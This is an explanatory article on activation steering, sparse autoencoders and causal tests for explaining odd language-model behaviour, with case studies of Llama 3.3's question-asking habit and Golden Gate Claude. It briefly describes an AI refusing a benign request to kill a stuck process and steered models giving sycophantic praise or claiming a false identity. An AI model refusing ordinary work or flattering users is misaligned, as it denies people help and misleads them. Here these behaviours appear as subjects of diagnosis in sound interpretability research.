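# Steering vectors and activation steering as a way to explain unexpected model behaviour

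## Background: what happens inside a model and what needs explaining

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering the numbers it computes as it runs. A researcher looks for a pattern of numbers that represents a concept, then adds or removes that pattern partway through the computation. The input text and the trained model stay the same. Developers use the method to control models, and researchers also use it to test what causes a behaviour. If adding a concept's pattern produces a strange behaviour, and removing it stops that behaviour when it occurs without steering, the concept is a candidate cause.

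How much that experiment proves depends on what such a pattern is, and on what sort of cause one was looking for.

### One prompt, step by step

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the model to predict the next piece of a text. Almost all current chat assistants use a design called the transformer. For example, given the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table" (Levine 2026, *Math for AI safety*), a transformer should predict "are" rather than "is" as the next word, because the subject is "keys", even though "table" is closer.

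The software first cuts the text into five tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) compares the embedding to a definition without context, which is enough to guess that "pie" may follow "apple" but not much more.

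Each list then goes through a stack of layers, often several dozen. A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, so this is where the list for "table" can pick up the fact that the subject was plural. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's list separately and transforms what it finds there. Neither part replaces the list. Each reads it, computes something, and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, write this as

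$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is what layer $\ell$ passes on and $h'_\ell$ is the halfway result, after attention and before the MLP. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) The list of numbers that the model holds at one layer for one token is an activation. The running activation that every layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream, and each token has its own.

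The formula implies that the activation at any point is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Steering depends on this, because a vector that a researcher adds at layer 15 joins the sum in the same way as a vector that layer 15 computed, and layer 16 receives the two already added together.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. After a plural subject, for example, "are" should get a higher probability than "is". The software draws one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-token answer takes 300 passes, so a modest change to the activations, repeated on every pass, can shape the whole answer.

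### Concepts as directions

Anyone who holds a model's weights can print out its activations, but these are thousands of unlabelled numbers. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports that each concept is spread over many of these numbers, or neurons, and that each neuron takes part in many concepts. In the residual stream, there was never much reason to expect each number to stand for one concept, because no operation there gives individual numbers a special role. Rotating the coordinates and adjusting the weights to match leaves the model's computation exactly the same.

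Researchers settled on the direction as their unit of analysis. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a small example, a model with three neurons. If the model's average activation over many texts about cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35), the arrow from zero to that point is a candidate for the cat direction. To measure how much "cat" a new activation contains, we shrink the arrow to length 1, which gives about (0.92, 0, 0.40), then multiply it with the activation number by number and add the results. An activation of (0.5, 0.9, 0.2) scores about 0.54. Its largest number, 0.9, contributes nothing because the cat direction is zero in that position.

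The linear representation hypothesis holds that some concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. Barez and colleagues divide it into two claims. The first is that how far an activation extends along a direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The second is that adding the direction to the activation, or subtracting it, changes the model's behaviour accordingly. In the example of the keys, a researcher investigating the first claim could look for a rule that predicts from the activation at "table" whether the subject is plural. For the second, she could look for a vector that makes "are" more likely when she adds it. Levine points out that the rule and the vector are not guaranteed to match, and that relating them requires a further assumption about the geometry of the space.

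*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives a practical reason for a network to store concepts as directions. Most of a network's computation consists of linear operations, multiplying and adding, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction. Other formats would need more layers to decode. The paper also cites an earlier result on word embeddings, in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified mathematical model of language to show that next-token prediction and the usual training procedure together favour linear structure.

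In the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, every activation is approximately a weighted sum of concept directions $\phi_i$ with weights $\alpha_i$, so $h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$. In the weak form, this holds only for some concepts. The strong form looks doubtful. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some concepts occupy several dimensions and cannot be broken down into single directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

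Steering can work if only the weak form holds, provided the model represents the concept under study as a direction. Even then, the direction reflects any bias in the texts used to find it. For example, a model may have separate cat directions for pets, biology and metaphors, and the researcher may have found only one of them. Barez and colleagues also stress that a direction that pushes a model toward refusing requests is not necessarily the only place where the model represents refusal.

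### More concepts than dimensions

An activation has thousands of numbers, while a large model seems to distinguish millions of concepts. If every concept needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a model could represent only as many concepts as an activation has numbers. The superposition hypothesis is that models represent more concepts than this by using directions that aren't all at right angles to each other.

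For example, five concepts can share two dimensions if each is represented by an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a regular pentagon to a different corner, with neighbouring arrows 72 degrees apart. If only concept 1 is present, reading along arrow 1 correctly gives 1. But reading along either neighbour gives 0.31, and reading along either of the two far arrows gives −0.81, even though those concepts are absent. This false signal is called interference. A network can tolerate it because its nonlinear steps cut off negative values and can suppress small positive ones. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, reading along arrow 1 gives 1.31 instead of 1, and the errors grow as more concepts become active. The arrangement therefore works when few concepts are active at a time. This is roughly true of language, since a text about the Eiffel Tower, for instance, seldom involves quantum physics.

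Real activations have many more dimensions than a sheet of paper, and the number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Beckmann and Queloz repeat a popular but mistaken estimate that 100 dimensions easily hold 100,000 vectors at 88 to 92 degrees from one another. Once the directions far outnumber the $n$ dimensions, the typical overlap between two of them is at least about $1/\sqrt{n}$ (the Welch bound). For 100 dimensions, that means angles of around 84 degrees. With 4,096 dimensions, a common size in open models, the bound allows about 89 degrees.

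Overlap matters for steering because pushing along one arrow also pushes along its neighbours. In the pentagon, adding three units of concept 1 raises the reading for concept 2 by 0.93, almost as much as if the text had been about concept 2. Two unrelated concepts in a real model overlap far less than that. But Anthropic found that related concepts, which a researcher would most like to tell apart, tend to lie close together.

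Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in very small networks but say it is unclear how far the result extends to real ones. Neurons that respond to many concepts do not prove it because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes, they also appear when directions are at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. Beckmann and Queloz compare the idea to caloric theory, an old account of heat as a fluid that was useful but false. The superposition hypothesis has been useful because it led researchers to search for overlapping directions with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary.

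### Unexpected behaviour and its three causes

A model's behaviour is unexpected when the request does not call for it and the model's usual behaviour gives no reason to predict it. For example, a model might keep mentioning one animal in a conversation about tax forms, or refuse to explain how to kill a stuck process on a laptop. It might also turn abusive after twenty polite messages, or begin to describe itself as somebody else. Anthropic once deliberately produced a fixation like the first example, in a version of Claude that mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge in most of its replies. Unexpected behaviour is often intermittent because the software draws each token at random from the model's probabilities, so one strange answer is little evidence of how often it would recur.

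"Why did it do that?" can mean at least three things. Take the refusal about the stuck process.

The prompt cause is whatever in the input triggered the refusal, perhaps the word "kill". The natural check is to ask how to "stop" the process instead and see whether the model answers.

The internal cause is the state inside the model that led from those words to a refusal. The activations may have extended far along a direction for violence, or they may have extended along a direction for refusing, with no sign of violence. The difference matters for repairing the model, because only in the first case has it misclassified the request as dangerous.

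The training cause is the data or reward that produced that state. Perhaps the examples of proper refusals contained many requests with violent verbs, nearly all of them dangerous.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) formalises the same division. To explain a given output, a researcher can assign scores to the features of the input, the components of the model, or the individual training examples. The three methods use similar mathematics, but their answers are not interchangeable. A researcher who has established that "kill" triggers the refusal still does not know which internal state the word triggers, or how the model acquired that state. It could have come from any of several training stages, and the finished weights do not record what each stage contributed. According to Levine, developers usually train a model first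 on a large body of text, then to follow instructions and satisfy human preferences. In recent years, many have added a stage that shapes the model's character and another that rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming.

Steering can test whether a model's activations cause a behaviour. The researcher holds the prompt and the weights constant and changes only the activations, so if the refusal rate changes by more than chance, the change in activations caused it. Reading a direction without changing it cannot show this. In Levine's example, seeing smoke is a good reason to expect fire, but a smoke machine does not start one. Similarly, a direction that is always active before a refusal might accompany the refusal without causing it.

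If adding a direction makes the model refuse, the resulting state can produce refusals, but the refusal the user originally met may have had a different cause. Barez and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell whether a mechanism is sufficient on its own or is one of several working together. Removing the direction in the case that puzzled the user tests more directly whether it caused that refusal. Steering can only provide a lead on causes in the prompt or in training. A researcher can measure which prompts push activations along the direction, or look for the stage of training at which it first affected behaviour, but these are comparisons between prompts and between versions of the model, and they need their own evidence.

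### System prompts, fine-tuning and steering

Two more familiar ways to change how a model behaves are system prompts and fine-tuning. A system prompt is text that developers attach to every input, such as an instruction to answer as a pirate. The model processes its tokens like any others, which changes the activations, but nobody chooses the directions in which they change. Fine-tuning is further training on extra data, and it changes the weights for every later prompt. Steering changes the activations directly during the run and leaves the text and weights as they were, so the model returns to its original behaviour once the researcher stops steering.

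Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the announcement of the bridge demonstration, draws this same contrast. Researchers can test a prompt cause by editing the text, a training cause by retraining without the suspect data, and an internal cause by steering. Retraining a large model is slow and expensive. A system prompt that tells a model to talk about a bridge would make it do so often, but would not show which internal state was responsible.

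Anthropic calls its intervention "precise" and "surgical". Those words fairly describe the edit itself, since the researchers know which direction they changed, at which layer and by how much. It is less certain that the edit affected only one concept, because directions overlap.

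## How a steering vector is built, applied and tested

A researcher must find a direction before editing it. One way is to choose a behaviour and compare texts that show it with texts that don't. The other is to take a huge sample of activations, with no particular behaviour in mind, and extract many candidate directions from it at once.

### Finding a direction by contrast

By 2016, researchers were already shifting activations in image generators along a direction for smiles. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) showed in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* that two short prompts can be enough to build a steering vector for a language model. They recorded the model's activations at one layer for the prompts "Love" and "Hate", then subtracted the second set from the first. They multiplied the difference by a chosen strength and added it at the same layer while the model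 processed a new prompt. The unsteered model continued "I hate you because" with an insult, while the steered model continued it with a declaration of love. Nobody had trained the model to handle activations modified this way, and Turner and colleagues were surprised that it could.

A single pair gives a noisy vector. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but they also differ in spelling, in frequency and in the phrases they usually appear in, and the subtraction keeps all of these differences. Turner and colleagues tried many pairs before they found good ones, and they list some that failed.

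Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced the noise by averaging over hundreds of contrast pairs. (Later papers often cite this work as Rimsky et al.) Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two different answers appended. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. The first version ends with the letter for "yes", the second with the letter for "no", and everything before the letter is identical. The steering vector for layer $L$ is the average difference at the position of the letter:

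$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n) \in \mathcal{D}} \left[ a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs, $p$ is the question, $c_p$ and $c_n$ are the answers with and without the behaviour, and $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$. The result equals the mean activation of the positive examples minus the mean activation of the negative ones.

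To see what the averaging does, suppose there are two pairs and each activation has three numbers. The first pair gives (3, 2, 2) and (2, 1.2, 1.4), a difference of (1, 0.8, 0.6). The second gives (1, 1, 1) and (2, 0.6, 0), a difference of (−1, 0.4, 1). The average difference is (0, 0.6, 0.8). The first number went up in one pair and down by the same amount in the other, so the change had nothing to do with the behaviour and cancelled out.

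Only differences that vary from pair to pair cancel in this way. If "A" were the positive answer to every question, the vector would contain the difference between the letters A and B as well as the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations at this position always separate by letter, so they looked for a second separation, by behaviour, which appeared about a third of the way through the layers. In one dataset it was absent at layer 9 but clear at layer 10.

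### Finding a direction with a dictionary

Researchers can only build a contrast vector for a behaviour they have thought to contrast. This is a problem when the behaviour is unexpected, because they may not know which concept is involved. A sparse autoencoder supplies a list of candidate features in advance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet.

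The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present in an activation $x$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot x + b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i\right)$$

$W^{\mathrm{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is a list of learned numbers, the same length as the activation, used to detect feature $i$. The encoder multiplies each number by the corresponding number in the activation, sums the products and adds a learned offset $b^{\mathrm{enc}}_i$. ReLU replaces a negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or has a positive strength.

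The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the activation from those strengths:

$$\hat{x} = b^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

$F$ is the number of features, $b^{\mathrm{dec}}$ is a fixed starting point, and $W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$, the one a researcher would steer with. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible on average over many activations:

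$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i} \rVert_2 \right]$$

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second penalizes every active feature, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could spread each activation over thousands of features that need not mean anything. The penalty includes the length of the direction, $\lVert W^{\mathrm{dec}}_{\cdot,i} \rVert_2$, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

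In the trained autoencoders, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructed activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. The autoencoders therefore miss up to 35% of the variance, which could include the cause of a strange behaviour. Templeton and colleagues also think they may be orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the model.

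Training produces a direction for each feature but no label. To label a feature, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common, or have another language model do so. Templeton and colleagues then had Claude 3 Opus score about 1,000 examples that activated a feature, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). For the four features they examined this way, strong activations matched their labels well and weak ones less so. They found it much harder to measure the reverse, whether a feature responds to every text that fits its label.

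Even a good label for a feature warrants only limited confidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that such a label predicts when the feature will be active, which is a correlation and doesn't establish what the feature does. They also cite work in which automatically generated labels scored well even on random structure.

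### Adding, projecting out and clamping

A researcher can use a direction $d$ of length 1 in several ways. In the example above, the direction is $d = (0, 0.6, 0.8)$. The activation $x = (3, 1, 0)$ has a component of $x \cdot d = 0 + 0.6 + 0 = 0.6$ along it.

| Intervention | Formula | New activation | Extent along $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding with strength 5 | $x + 5d$ | (3, 4, 4) | 5.6 |
| Projecting out | $x - (x \cdot d)\,d$ | (3, 0.64, −0.48) | 0 |
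| Setting to 5 | $x - (x \cdot d)\,d + 5d$ | (3, 3.64, 3.52) | 5 |

Adding the vector moves every token's activation by the same amount, so a token that already had more of the concept than the others still does. Setting the component along the vector to a fixed value, such as 5, removes those differences, and projecting the vector out makes the component 0 for every token.

Subtracting a fixed amount of a vector is different from removing the activation's component along it. Subtracting $5d$ from our activation changes its component along the direction from 0.6 to −4.4, which may represent the opposite of the concept, or nothing the model normally represents. The help page for Neuronpedia's *Steering*, a public tool, describes a negative strength as removing the feature, but the tool's default method subtracts a fixed amount. The tool also offers a method that multiplies the component along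 the vector and another that caps it. With a cap of 0.5, our activation's component would drop from 0.6 to 0.5, while a token with a component of 0.2 would be unchanged.

Clamping a feature from a sparse autoencoder resembles the last row of the table, except that the feature's strength is the encoder's output $f_i(x)$. This usually differs from $x \cdot d$ because the encoder has its own weights and offset. Setting the output to $c$ changes the rebuilt activation by $(c - f_i(x))\,d$. Suppose the encoder's weights equal $d$ and its offset is −1. The output is then ReLU(0.6 − 1) = 0, so the feature is off. Clamping it to 5 adds $5d$ and gives (3, 4, 4), the same as plain addition. Clamping it to 0 changes nothing, whereas projecting out $d$ would remove the 0.6 component along it. One researcher could therefore correctly report that switching the feature off has no effect, while another correctly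 reports that removing its direction from the same model changes the behaviour.

### Layer, position and strength

Steering at too early a layer may fail because the model hasn't formed the concept yet, while steering too late leaves few layers to act on the change. The best layer varies considerably between experiments. Turner and colleagues used a vector to make GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model, talk about weddings. They got the best results at layer 6, where over 90% of the steered texts contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without steering. Panickssery and colleagues found layer 13 best in a 32-layer version of Llama 2. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered concepts such as Paris in Qwen3 models. The best layer was about four fifths of the way through in all five sizes up to 14 billion parameters, but they measured the probability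 of particular words, which may favour layers close to the output.

Researchers also choose which tokens to steer. Turner and colleagues added their vector at the start of the prompt and relied on attention in later layers to carry the effect forward. Panickssery and colleagues added theirs at every token after the prompt, so it acted directly on each word of the answer. Chat models also receive special tokens that mark where a turn begins, and Neuronpedia lets users choose whether to steer those.

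Strength is the setting most likely to mislead. A steering strength of 2 means nothing by itself, since activations are much longer in some models than in others. Wu and colleagues therefore express the push as a fraction $c$ of the activation's own length:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h \rVert\, \hat{d}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the direction scaled to length 1. They found that the same raw setting displaced the activation by anything from 12% to 27% of its length across the five Qwen3 models, with no regular relation to model size. With raw settings and one particular way of scoring, larger models seemed to be easier to steer. The trend disappeared when they corrected any one of these choices.

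Wu and colleagues found that the effect of steering rises with steering strength, peaks at a low or intermediate value and then falls, because strong steering degrades all of the model's output. Panickssery and colleagues also saw text quality drop at large multipliers and limited the range they used.

With this many settings, some combination is likely to look good by luck. To guard against this, researchers can choose the layer and strength on one set of examples and measure the effect on another. The share of concepts that passed Wu and colleagues' tests ranged from 25% to 88% across model sizes when they picked a layer and strength by hand, and from 71% to 100% when they chose the settings on separate concepts. They caution that the two sets of figures come from different procedures. Even careful tuning doesn't make every vector reliable. Braun (2025) reports in *Understanding Unreliability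 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that effects vary between prompts and are unreliable for many behaviours.

### What an explanation has to pass

Someone who only wants to control a model can stop once the steering works. Someone who wants to know why the model behaved oddly has more to do:

1. Check that the direction is active when the behaviour occurs naturally, and less active when it doesn't.
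2. Add the direction where the behaviour would not normally occur, and see whether it appears (the sufficiency test).
3. Remove the direction where the behaviour does occur, and see whether it goes away (the necessity test).
4. Repeat the interventions with a meaningless direction of equal length, which should not have the same effect (the random-direction control).
5. Check for side effects, meaning whether the model can still do everything else.

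One feature found by Templeton and colleagues illustrates the first two. It was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code, and on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, but not on a misspelled word in English prose. It was also active on division by zero. These observations support the label "error in code" but, as they acknowledge, don't show what the feature does. To test that, they gave the model correct code and clamped the feature to three times its highest natural value, and the model made up an error message. When they gave it faulty code and clamped the feature to minus five times that value, the model predicted the output that the code would have had without the fault.

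The second clamp set the feature to a negative value, which the encoder never outputs. Ordinary text therefore cannot put the model in that state, at least as the encoder measures it, so the clamp doesn't quite test whether the feature is necessary. Clamping to zero would have come closer to showing what happens without the feature.

Passing the first check does not predict passing the second, either. When Wu and colleagues clamped the single neurons that responded most selectively to a concept, the output got worse and the concept did not appear. Directions built from many neurons did steer the model.

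The sufficiency test shows only what could cause a behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning, points out that steering may bypass the computation that would normally have produced the feature. If so, the experiment doesn't show how the feature arises without steering. Strong steering makes this worse because it can push activations outside their normal range. In the toy example, steering raised the activation's component along the direction from 0.6 to 5.6. If no prompt ever produces 5.6, the experiment shows how the model behaves in a state it never enters without steering.

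The necessity test counts for more because it starts from the behaviour that needs explaining, but it can still mislead. The behaviour may persist because the model has a second route to it, or because a later layer restores the direction. It may also disappear for an unrelated reason, such as the edit damaging the model so much that it no longer produces coherent answers. Even a clean result is an average over the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues would accept the conclusion that intervening at this point changes the behaviour under these conditions, but not that this is *the* mechanism or that the result will hold for other kinds of prompts.

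Controls help test whether a steering vector changes behaviour merely by damaging the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares contrast vectors with three kinds of meaningless direction. The first has the same length as the real vector. The second is built from the same contrast pairs with the labels shuffled, so it contains whatever the examples have in common but not the behaviour. The third and strictest is scaled to disturb the model's answers to unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. The real vectors shifted behaviour by 0.124 on the paper's scale, while all three kinds of control stayed near zero. Because each comparison used only 20 random directions, the paper treats its check of individual vectors as descriptive.

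Wu and colleagues also test whether a vector is specific to its concept. A Paris vector has to make words about Paris more likely than words about Tokyo, and a Tokyo vector has to do the reverse, so a vector that only makes the model produce text about cities in general would fail.

Researchers usually check for side effects by running an ordinary test with the steering switched on. Turner and colleagues added the wedding vector while GPT-2-XL completed about 30,000 factual sentences, and its accuracy hardly changed. Panickssery and colleagues used ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and also found no significant loss. Neither test would detect a change in tone or a greater tendency to agree with the user.

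### The whole sequence on one behaviour

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applies most of these tests to one odd habit of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, which often replied to everyday requests with a question instead of an answer. The study gave six leading models 100 such requests, each with a mild conflict of values in the background, such as "Comfort a friend whose father just passed away." Four of the models nearly always did as asked, but Llama gave a "derail" on 42 of the 100. The study uses this term for any response that goes off task or asks for clarification without clearly complying, refusing or offering an alternative. A panel of language models assigned the labels by majority vote.

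The first step was to test whether the model's internal state distinguishes the two outcomes before it starts writing. Jalal-Kamali recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from it whether a derail would follow. On prompts it had not seen, the best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where guessing gives 0.5. A probe trained on a much smaller Llama model, which had not produced any of these responses, reached 0.72 on the same prompts. So a good part of what the probe detects is that some requests are vaguer than others, which any competent model represents. Only the remaining 14 or so points suggest something particular to the large model, and some of those may only reflect that a larger model represents the same prompt in more detail.

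For the steering vector, Jalal-Kamali took half of the prompts and subtracted the mean activation of the others from the mean activation of the derails, at layer 40 of 80. These are not contrast pairs in the strict sense, because the two groups contain different requests. The vector may therefore include differences in subject matter along with the difference in behaviour. The study then added it at every token while the model answered the other 50 prompts:

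| Steering strength | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derails | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The paper's abstract describes this as driving the behaviour from 0% to 86%, which compares subtracting the vector with adding it. The unsteered rate was 40%, so adding the vector roughly doubled the rate and subtracting it eliminated the behaviour. The steady climb is good evidence that the vector did not merely break the model, and the answers also stayed fluent throughout. But a strength of 12 is large, since the typical activation at that layer has a length of 12.1. The study does not report how far apart derailed and ordinary answers naturally lie along the direction, so it is unclear whether any real prompt moves the model as far as the strongest push did.

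The necessity test is more informative here. Jalal-Kamali projected the direction out at all 80 layers, so that later layers could not restore it, and derails fell from 21 of 50 to 9. With the two halves of the prompts swapped, derails fell from 23 to 5. The two halves gave similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.82 (1 means identical, 0 means at right angles). The direction therefore accounts for most of the derails that occur without steering, but something else produces the rest.

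Projecting out a random direction left the counts almost unchanged, at 19 and 23, though it did alter the wording of most answers. This control is weaker than it sounds. The random vector was as long as the learned one, but length doesn't affect projecting out, which removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for about 1/90 of an activation's length, or around 0.13 out of 12. The learned direction very likely accounts for more. A control matched for disturbance, like the strictest one in *How Far Can You Steer?*, would have been a fairer comparison. Jalal-Kamali also used the random direction only for removal, and did not test the steered model's general abilities.

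The study is a single-author preprint on one open model, using 100 prompts that the author wrote or reviewed, so its result needs to be replicated elsewhere. It gives fairly good evidence that a direction at layer 40 is part of why Llama responds to requests with questions. It is less clear what the direction represents. It could represent the judgement that a request is too vague, in which case asking is sensible and the odd behaviour is how readily the model classifies requests as vague. Or it could represent the act of asking, whatever the request. Measuring how active the direction is on plainly vague requests that Llama answers anyway could help distinguish the two. High activity would favour the first interpretation.

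## Golden Gate Claude: a fixation made on purpose

In May 2024, Anthropic's researchers gave a model a strange habit by strengthening a single feature. They knew the internal cause before they saw the behaviour, whereas nobody knew in advance why Llama answered requests with questions. The resulting model, Golden Gate Claude, is a useful example of what a fixation looks like when one feature is responsible. It is much harder to reason backwards from this example to explain a fixation that nobody caused on purpose.

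Templeton and colleagues published their work on Claude 3 Sonnet on 21 May, less than three months after Anthropic released the model. The largest of their three dictionaries had 34 million features, but only roughly 12 million were active in a sample of 10 million tokens; the other 65% or so never were. They trained the dictionaries on data that contained no images and no conversations between a user and an assistant.

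### The bridge feature

The demonstration used the feature labelled 34M/31164353, which is entry 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. Its strongest activations are nearly all on text that refers to the Golden Gate Bridge.

To check that the feature responds to the bridge and not just its English name, Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed any English in brackets. The bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature on every sentence. It was also active on pictures of the bridge. Some features respond to almost any picture, so the researchers discarded those that were also active on a photograph of Taylor Swift. The bridge feature was the strongest of those that remained.

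It is not the only feature that responds to the bridge, though. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the next four features in order of strength were:

- one for the word "bridge" in many languages
- one for words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
- one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu and Times Square.

An ordinary mention of the bridge therefore activates a group of features. Other features have directions close to the bridge's, including those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two other San Francisco sights. Larger dictionaries divide this area more finely. The smallest has one San Francisco feature, which splits into two in the middle-sized dictionary and eleven in the largest.

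Claude 3 Opus scored texts for four features, including the bridge feature, from 0 (completely irrelevant) to 3. Texts with strong activations consistently scored high.

A critic objected that this is true only of the feature's strongest activations. Weak activations are far more common, and by the critic's reading of the paper's chart, the median text that activates the feature scores 0. If so, the label describes the feature's rare extremes but not its typical activations. This is easy to miss because the paper samples its example texts from evenly spaced bands of activation strength, which makes strong activations look more common than they are.

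Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the feature becomes less specific as its activation weakens, and they offer several possible reasons without settling on one. The strength might represent the model's confidence that the bridge is present. The feature might respond strongly to central examples and weakly to related ones, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder might separate concepts imperfectly, or overlapping directions might interfere with each other. Their label might also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly at low strengths. They expect very weak activations to mean little, and they argue that the strongest ones matter most because they affect the model's behaviour most.

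The objection barely weakens the steering experiment, which used a strength far above any the critic was worried about. It is more serious for diagnosing a model, because faint activity in the bridge feature during a puzzling conversation is poor evidence that the model is representing the bridge at all.

### How the clamp works

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so replacing the real activation with an edited reconstruction would damage the model even before any steering. Templeton and colleagues avoid this by first splitting each activation $x$ into the reconstruction and whatever the reconstruction misses:

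$$x = \mathrm{SAE}(x) + \mathrm{error}(x)$$

They then set the chosen feature to a fixed strength $c$ inside the reconstruction, leave the error term as it was, add the two back together and let the later layers continue from there. If $f(x)$ is the feature's strength before the edit and $d$ is its direction, the new activation is

$$x' = \mathrm{SAE}(x) + \left(c - f(x)\right)d + \mathrm{error}(x) = x + \left(c - f(x)\right)d$$

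The reconstruction's errors cancel out, so clamping a feature to the strength it already had would leave the model unchanged, and any change in behaviour comes from the push along $d$. But if the autoencoder captured only part of a concept, the rest is in the error term, which the clamp doesn't change. This is harmless when researchers strengthen a feature, but when they clamp it to zero to see whether a behaviour stops, some of the concept may remain.

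Suppose the bridge feature's highest natural strength is 4 (an illustrative figure) and a researcher clamps it to ten times that, or 40. On a token in a question about money, where the feature is off, the clamp adds $40d$. On a token that names the bridge, where the feature is already at 4, the clamp adds $36d$, so the feature ends up at 40 on both tokens.

The researchers applied the clamp at every token in both the user's question and the model's answer, so the later layers received the same strong bridge signal from every word, including the words that refer to the assistant. This may be why the steered model claimed to be the bridge rather than just mentioning it often, but nobody has tested that explanation on this model.

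All the strengths in the paper are multiples of the feature's highest value on the autoencoder's training data. That value differs between features, so a clamp at 10 on one feature is not necessarily a bigger push than a clamp at 5 on another.

Ten times the maximum is a long way outside the natural range. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to leave that range to get interesting results, and they suspect that this is because they changed only one feature at a time. The list of features active on "Bridge" fits this suspicion, since a real mention of the bridge comes with several related features and the clamp supplies just one. At around a hundred times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token endlessly. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10. (The usable range can be narrow, as dlouapre found when steering an open model towards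 the Eiffel Tower.)

### What the steered model did

Asked "what is your physical form?", Claude would ordinarily answer that it had none, according to Anthropic. With the bridge feature amplified, it claimed to be "the iconic bridge itself", in the words that VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* quoted. Templeton and colleagues got this change of identity at ten times the feature's maximum. They steered many other features too:

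| Feature | Strength (multiple of maximum) | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10 | Identified itself as the bridge |
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentioned a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't |
| Code error | 3 | Made up an error message for correct code |
| Code error | −5 | Predicted the output of faulty code as if the fault were absent |
| Addition in code | 5 | Gave the result of 1 × 2 as 3, and explained that the function adds |
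| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Called a user a genius for coining "Stop and smell the roses" |
| AI assistant | −2 | Described itself as a person |

These results are evidence for the labels because they come from a test the labels could have failed. The researchers chose each label by reading texts on which the feature was active. They then strengthened the feature in conversations where it was inactive, and the effect matched the label.

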